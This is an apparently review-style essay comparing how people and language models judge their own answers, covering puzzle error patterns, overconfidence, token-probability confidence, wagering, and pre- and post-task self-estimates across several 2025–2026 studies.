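The results need not conflict, because a system can make the same kinds of mistake as people without failing the same puzzles. Suppose two solvers each fail 20 of 100 puzzles, and each oversimplifies the rule on 12 of those 20. They make the same kinds of mistake in the same proportions. But if they share only four failed puzzles, the number expected by chance, κ between them is 0. LeGris and colleagues found similar kinds of error but only weak agreement about which puzzles were hard.

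One explanation is that people and models both settle for a rule that seems good enough, but differ in which features they easily detect. A person can see at a glance that a shape is symmetrical. GPT-OSS-120B reads only text, so it has to work out the symmetry from a string of symbols, though counting the cells may be easier for it. People and models will each oversimplify when the right rule depends on a feature that is hard for them to detect.

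Matching the kinds of error people make is also easier. LeGris and colleagues sorted errors into only eight categories, and any solver that nearly understands a puzzle is likely to use the wrong feature or leave out a step. Two very different solvers could therefore have similar totals in each category.

Most of these studies compare different models, which differ in training data and design as well as capability. Running GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort avoids this problem because the model stays the same. At higher effort, it solved nearly three times as many puzzles, oversimplified less and made errors that were harder to tell from people's. But the extra reasoning barely changed how closely its success rates matched people's across puzzles, with the correlation staying between 0.30 and 0.34 at every level.

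## Do language models misjudge their answers as people do?

Language models, like people, tend to be too sure of their answers. The resemblance is easy to overrate, because two systems can be equally overconfident and still differ in which answers they are sure of. In CogBattery, Hou and colleagues gave models the same written two-choice questions, in French, that 181 people had answered in an earlier study. Both groups rated their confidence in each answer:

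| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.2% | 65.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Overconfidence | 7 points | 20 points |
| Confidence discrimination | 0.714 | 0.573 |

Overall, the models were less accurate than people but more confident. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, scoring only a little above the 0.5 expected by chance. On this measure, 47 of the 54 models scored below the human average, while only 21 were both less accurate and more confident than people.

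### The probabilities behind an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. Counting only the two answers, A has 75% of the probability. This figure can measure the model's confidence without relying on what the model writes about itself.

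Hou and colleagues reran 51 models to collect these token probabilities. In the 41 models with enough usable data, token probabilities had a discrimination score of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence. Across the 48 models for which the researchers could calculate a score, the average was 0.705, about the same as for people's reports. Within a typical model, the two measures of confidence were only weakly related (rank correlation of 0.16).

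Most of these models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but much of it was missing from their stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found the same weakness on 2,487 medical questions. All the models stated confidence above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were above 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

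The comparison with people is a little unfair because a token probability measures the preference that produced the answer, while a person's rating is a report about that preference. People's reports, like models' reports, lose information. A closer human equivalent to token probability would be how often someone gives the same answer when asked again.

Token probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing "the answer should be C" distorts the probability the model then gives to C.

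The gap in stated confidence may also be closing. Among the nine largest models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, discrimination was only 0.026 below the human figure. With so few models, though, the true gap could be much larger or reversed.

### Bets that follow the label

Psychologists sometimes measure confidence by asking people to bet on their answers, since someone who can tell when they are right should bet more when they are. In CogBattery's version, models judged whether strings of letters followed the rules of an artificial grammar, then wagered one or two sweets. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same wager, and 29 of those always bet one sweet. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time but never bet more than one sweet.

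This could be mistaken for extreme caution. Hou and colleagues tested for caution by labelling the two wagers A and B and running the task again with the labels both ways round. A model that consistently bet low would have to change letters when the labels were swapped. Only 7 of 51 models reliably did anything like this, while 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever wager it stood for.

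Those 30 included 21 of the 36 models in the rerun that had originally always made the same bet. A preference for a label therefore accounts for most of the constant betting, though not necessarily all of it. The published data don't give the number of people who always made the same bet, so the models can't be compared with people on this measure.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested whether models show the same hard-easy effect as people. Across 11 models and several sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. In their own test, LifeEval, they give a model someone's sex and an age the person has reached, then ask it to guess the age at which the person will die and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability.

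For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest, as people tend to be.

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Many processes could produce such a signal. Similarly, a bathroom scale whose readings are all too close to 70 kg will overstate light people's weight and understate heavy people's, whatever is wrong inside it.

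*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared three models with the human pattern and found that their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. The models' confidence also changed when the researchers told them to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. These changes followed stereotypes, although accuracy stayed the same. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly imitate how a certain kind of person would talk.

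### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots on five tasks. In the first two, people and chatbots predicted the results of American football games (502 people) and the Oscars (106 people). Each chatbot's estimates of its own score were at least as accurate as people's, although the chatbots made few predictions.

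In the other three tasks, people and chatbots estimated their scores both before and after. They named 20 quick sketches (164 people), answered 22 trivia questions (110 people), and answered 30 questions about an unnamed university (110 people). Each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and the other tasks 100 times. There was a short practice round with feedback, but nobody learned their score in the main round. In this table, each cell gives the average estimate before, the estimate after, and the actual score in brackets:

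| | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

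On the sketches, ChatGPT and people had almost the same scores and made almost the same estimates beforehand. Their confidence discrimination was similar (0.76 and 0.79), and they were overconfident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. The match was unusually good on these measures, but after the task, people lowered their estimate slightly while ChatGPT raised its estimate by almost three sketches. Gemini named fewer than one sketch on average, then raised its estimate from 10 to more than 14.

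Claude Haiku lowered its estimate of its score in both of its tasks and came closer to its real score each time. This is an exception to Bittel's report, in the Carnegie Mellon University article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations.

People lowered their estimates in all three tasks, even in trivia, where their first estimate had been about right. Their second trivia estimate was below the 11 they could expect from guessing. Perhaps they felt less sure after a hard task, rather than having learned how well they were doing. That would improve the estimates of people who started out overconfident and make other people's worse.

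The trivia results also show how much the human standard depends on the questions. People's confidence ratings did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones (a discrimination score of 0.50), while Claude Sonnet scored 0.65. People and chatbots were overconfident about different trivia questions (correlations of 0.01 to 0.11), but about many of the same university questions (0.51 to 0.67).

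### What a model's 90% means

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between people and models in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions automatically, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Five models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). People were right 66% of the time and were 70% confident on average.

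When people were completely sure of an answer, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. But for every 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and 25 for GPT-4o. At 90% confidence, a person would therefore be right about 76% of the time and GPT-4o about 56%.

The researchers interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least overrate themselves most. But the steep slope also makes a small drop in the model's confidence a useful warning. Someone who knew the pattern could read "90%" as "a little better than a coin toss". The model may have a reasonable sense of which answers are doubtful but express it in far too narrow a range of numbers.

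Most users don't know about this pattern. In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points. It rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Answers that the model gave with 80% to 90% confidence made people more confident without making them more accurate.

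People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence. This makes a model more useful as an adviser, since it can be confident where a person is unsure, but it also makes the model a poor representation of human confidence.

### Do models monitor themselves at all?

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, write that people and models both tend to be overconfident. On the same task, their confidence can be similarly good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and training can improve the confidence judgements of both. Some evidence also suggests that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model's, which would be a little like introspection.

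Confidence may arise in similar ways in people and language models. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. This resembles Koriat's theory that people's confidence depends on how well the clues that come to mind agree. But the researcher does the repeated asking and counting, so the resemblance is partly between a theory of people and a method for measuring models.

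The main difference researchers see is that people seem to form a separate assessment of the thinking behind an answer, while a model may not do so unless prompted. Models are also more likely than people to confuse their own beliefs with a speaker's when they interpret uncertain statements.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) go much further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In their view, when a model writes "I'm not sure", it is only producing likely text, with no internal signal of uncertainty behind it. They add that a model can't suspend judgement because it must always produce some output.

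The results on token probabilities are hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no internal signal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that a token probability is part of answering, not a separate check on the answer. But in Koriat's theory, people's confidence also comes from the clues they use to choose an answer. A definition of confidence strict enough to exclude the models might therefore exclude much of human confidence. As for suspending judgement, a model can output "I don't know".

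A later study by Cash and Oppenheimer also counts against the word "entirely". According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), the study found that GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, could report how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people can.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons were small or are now old. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some could not be answered without inside knowledge, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

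Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105, where lower is better. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Varying its confidence from question to question improved that score by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% confidence in every answer, so varying their confidence cut the score by half. Nearly equal Brier scores can therefore occur despite a large difference in discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, though a single volunteer can't establish how people in general compare.

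Models released at about the same time can also err in opposite directions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a simple chart-reading quiz on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9%, close to its accuracy, but Fable 5's was 89.3%, which made it clearly underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, since it was about as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol but was right only 84.3% of the time.

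More capable models are not always better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.919 for this on 108 answers, but GPT-5-nano scored 0.644, well below the older GPT-4.1-nano at 0.873. Another model made no mistakes, so it could not be scored. Researchers will need harder questions as models improve, and people may not be able to answer those well enough to be compared with the models.

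The hardest questions so far come from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after checks, it gave an average chance of 61.7%, but it settled 9 (10.3%).

The model was overconfident by 51 points, yet its discrimination was 0.714, the same to three decimal places as people's in CogBattery. The match is a coincidence, because the model was predicting whether it could solve a problem, while the people were judging answers they had already given to quiz questions. The model also had only 9 successes, so by a standard approximation its true discrimination could be anywhere between about 0.52 and 0.91.

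Choosing problems by their high estimates probably increased the overconfidence, since some estimates are high only because of random error, as Erev and his colleagues explained. Human mathematicians who chose problems this way would face the same difficulty, but nobody asked any to make forecasts for these conjectures.

### A stricter test of shared confidence

Overconfidence in both people and a model is weak evidence that they judge their answers in the same way, because many different processes could produce it. Suppose 90% of the ways a system might produce confidence ratings would make it overconfident on hard questions. Even if a humanlike process always did so, finding overconfidence would multiply the odds in favour of that process by only about 1.1. The evidence is much stronger if the model is also overconfident on the same items as people, tells its right answers from its wrong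 ones as well as they do, and responds to feedback in the same way.

A researcher could test all three by giving people and a model questions on which they are about equally accurate, including some that mislead most people. If the model's confidence works like people's, the model should be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones on the misleading questions, and only on those.

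The researcher could then tell everyone their score and ask them to predict how they will do on two new sets of questions, one on the same subject and one on a different subject. Someone who has just done badly at naming sketches has good reason to expect trouble with more sketches, but much less reason to expect it with football results. If the model lowered both predictions equally after a low score, it would be reacting to bad news in general, without using what the score showed about its abilities.
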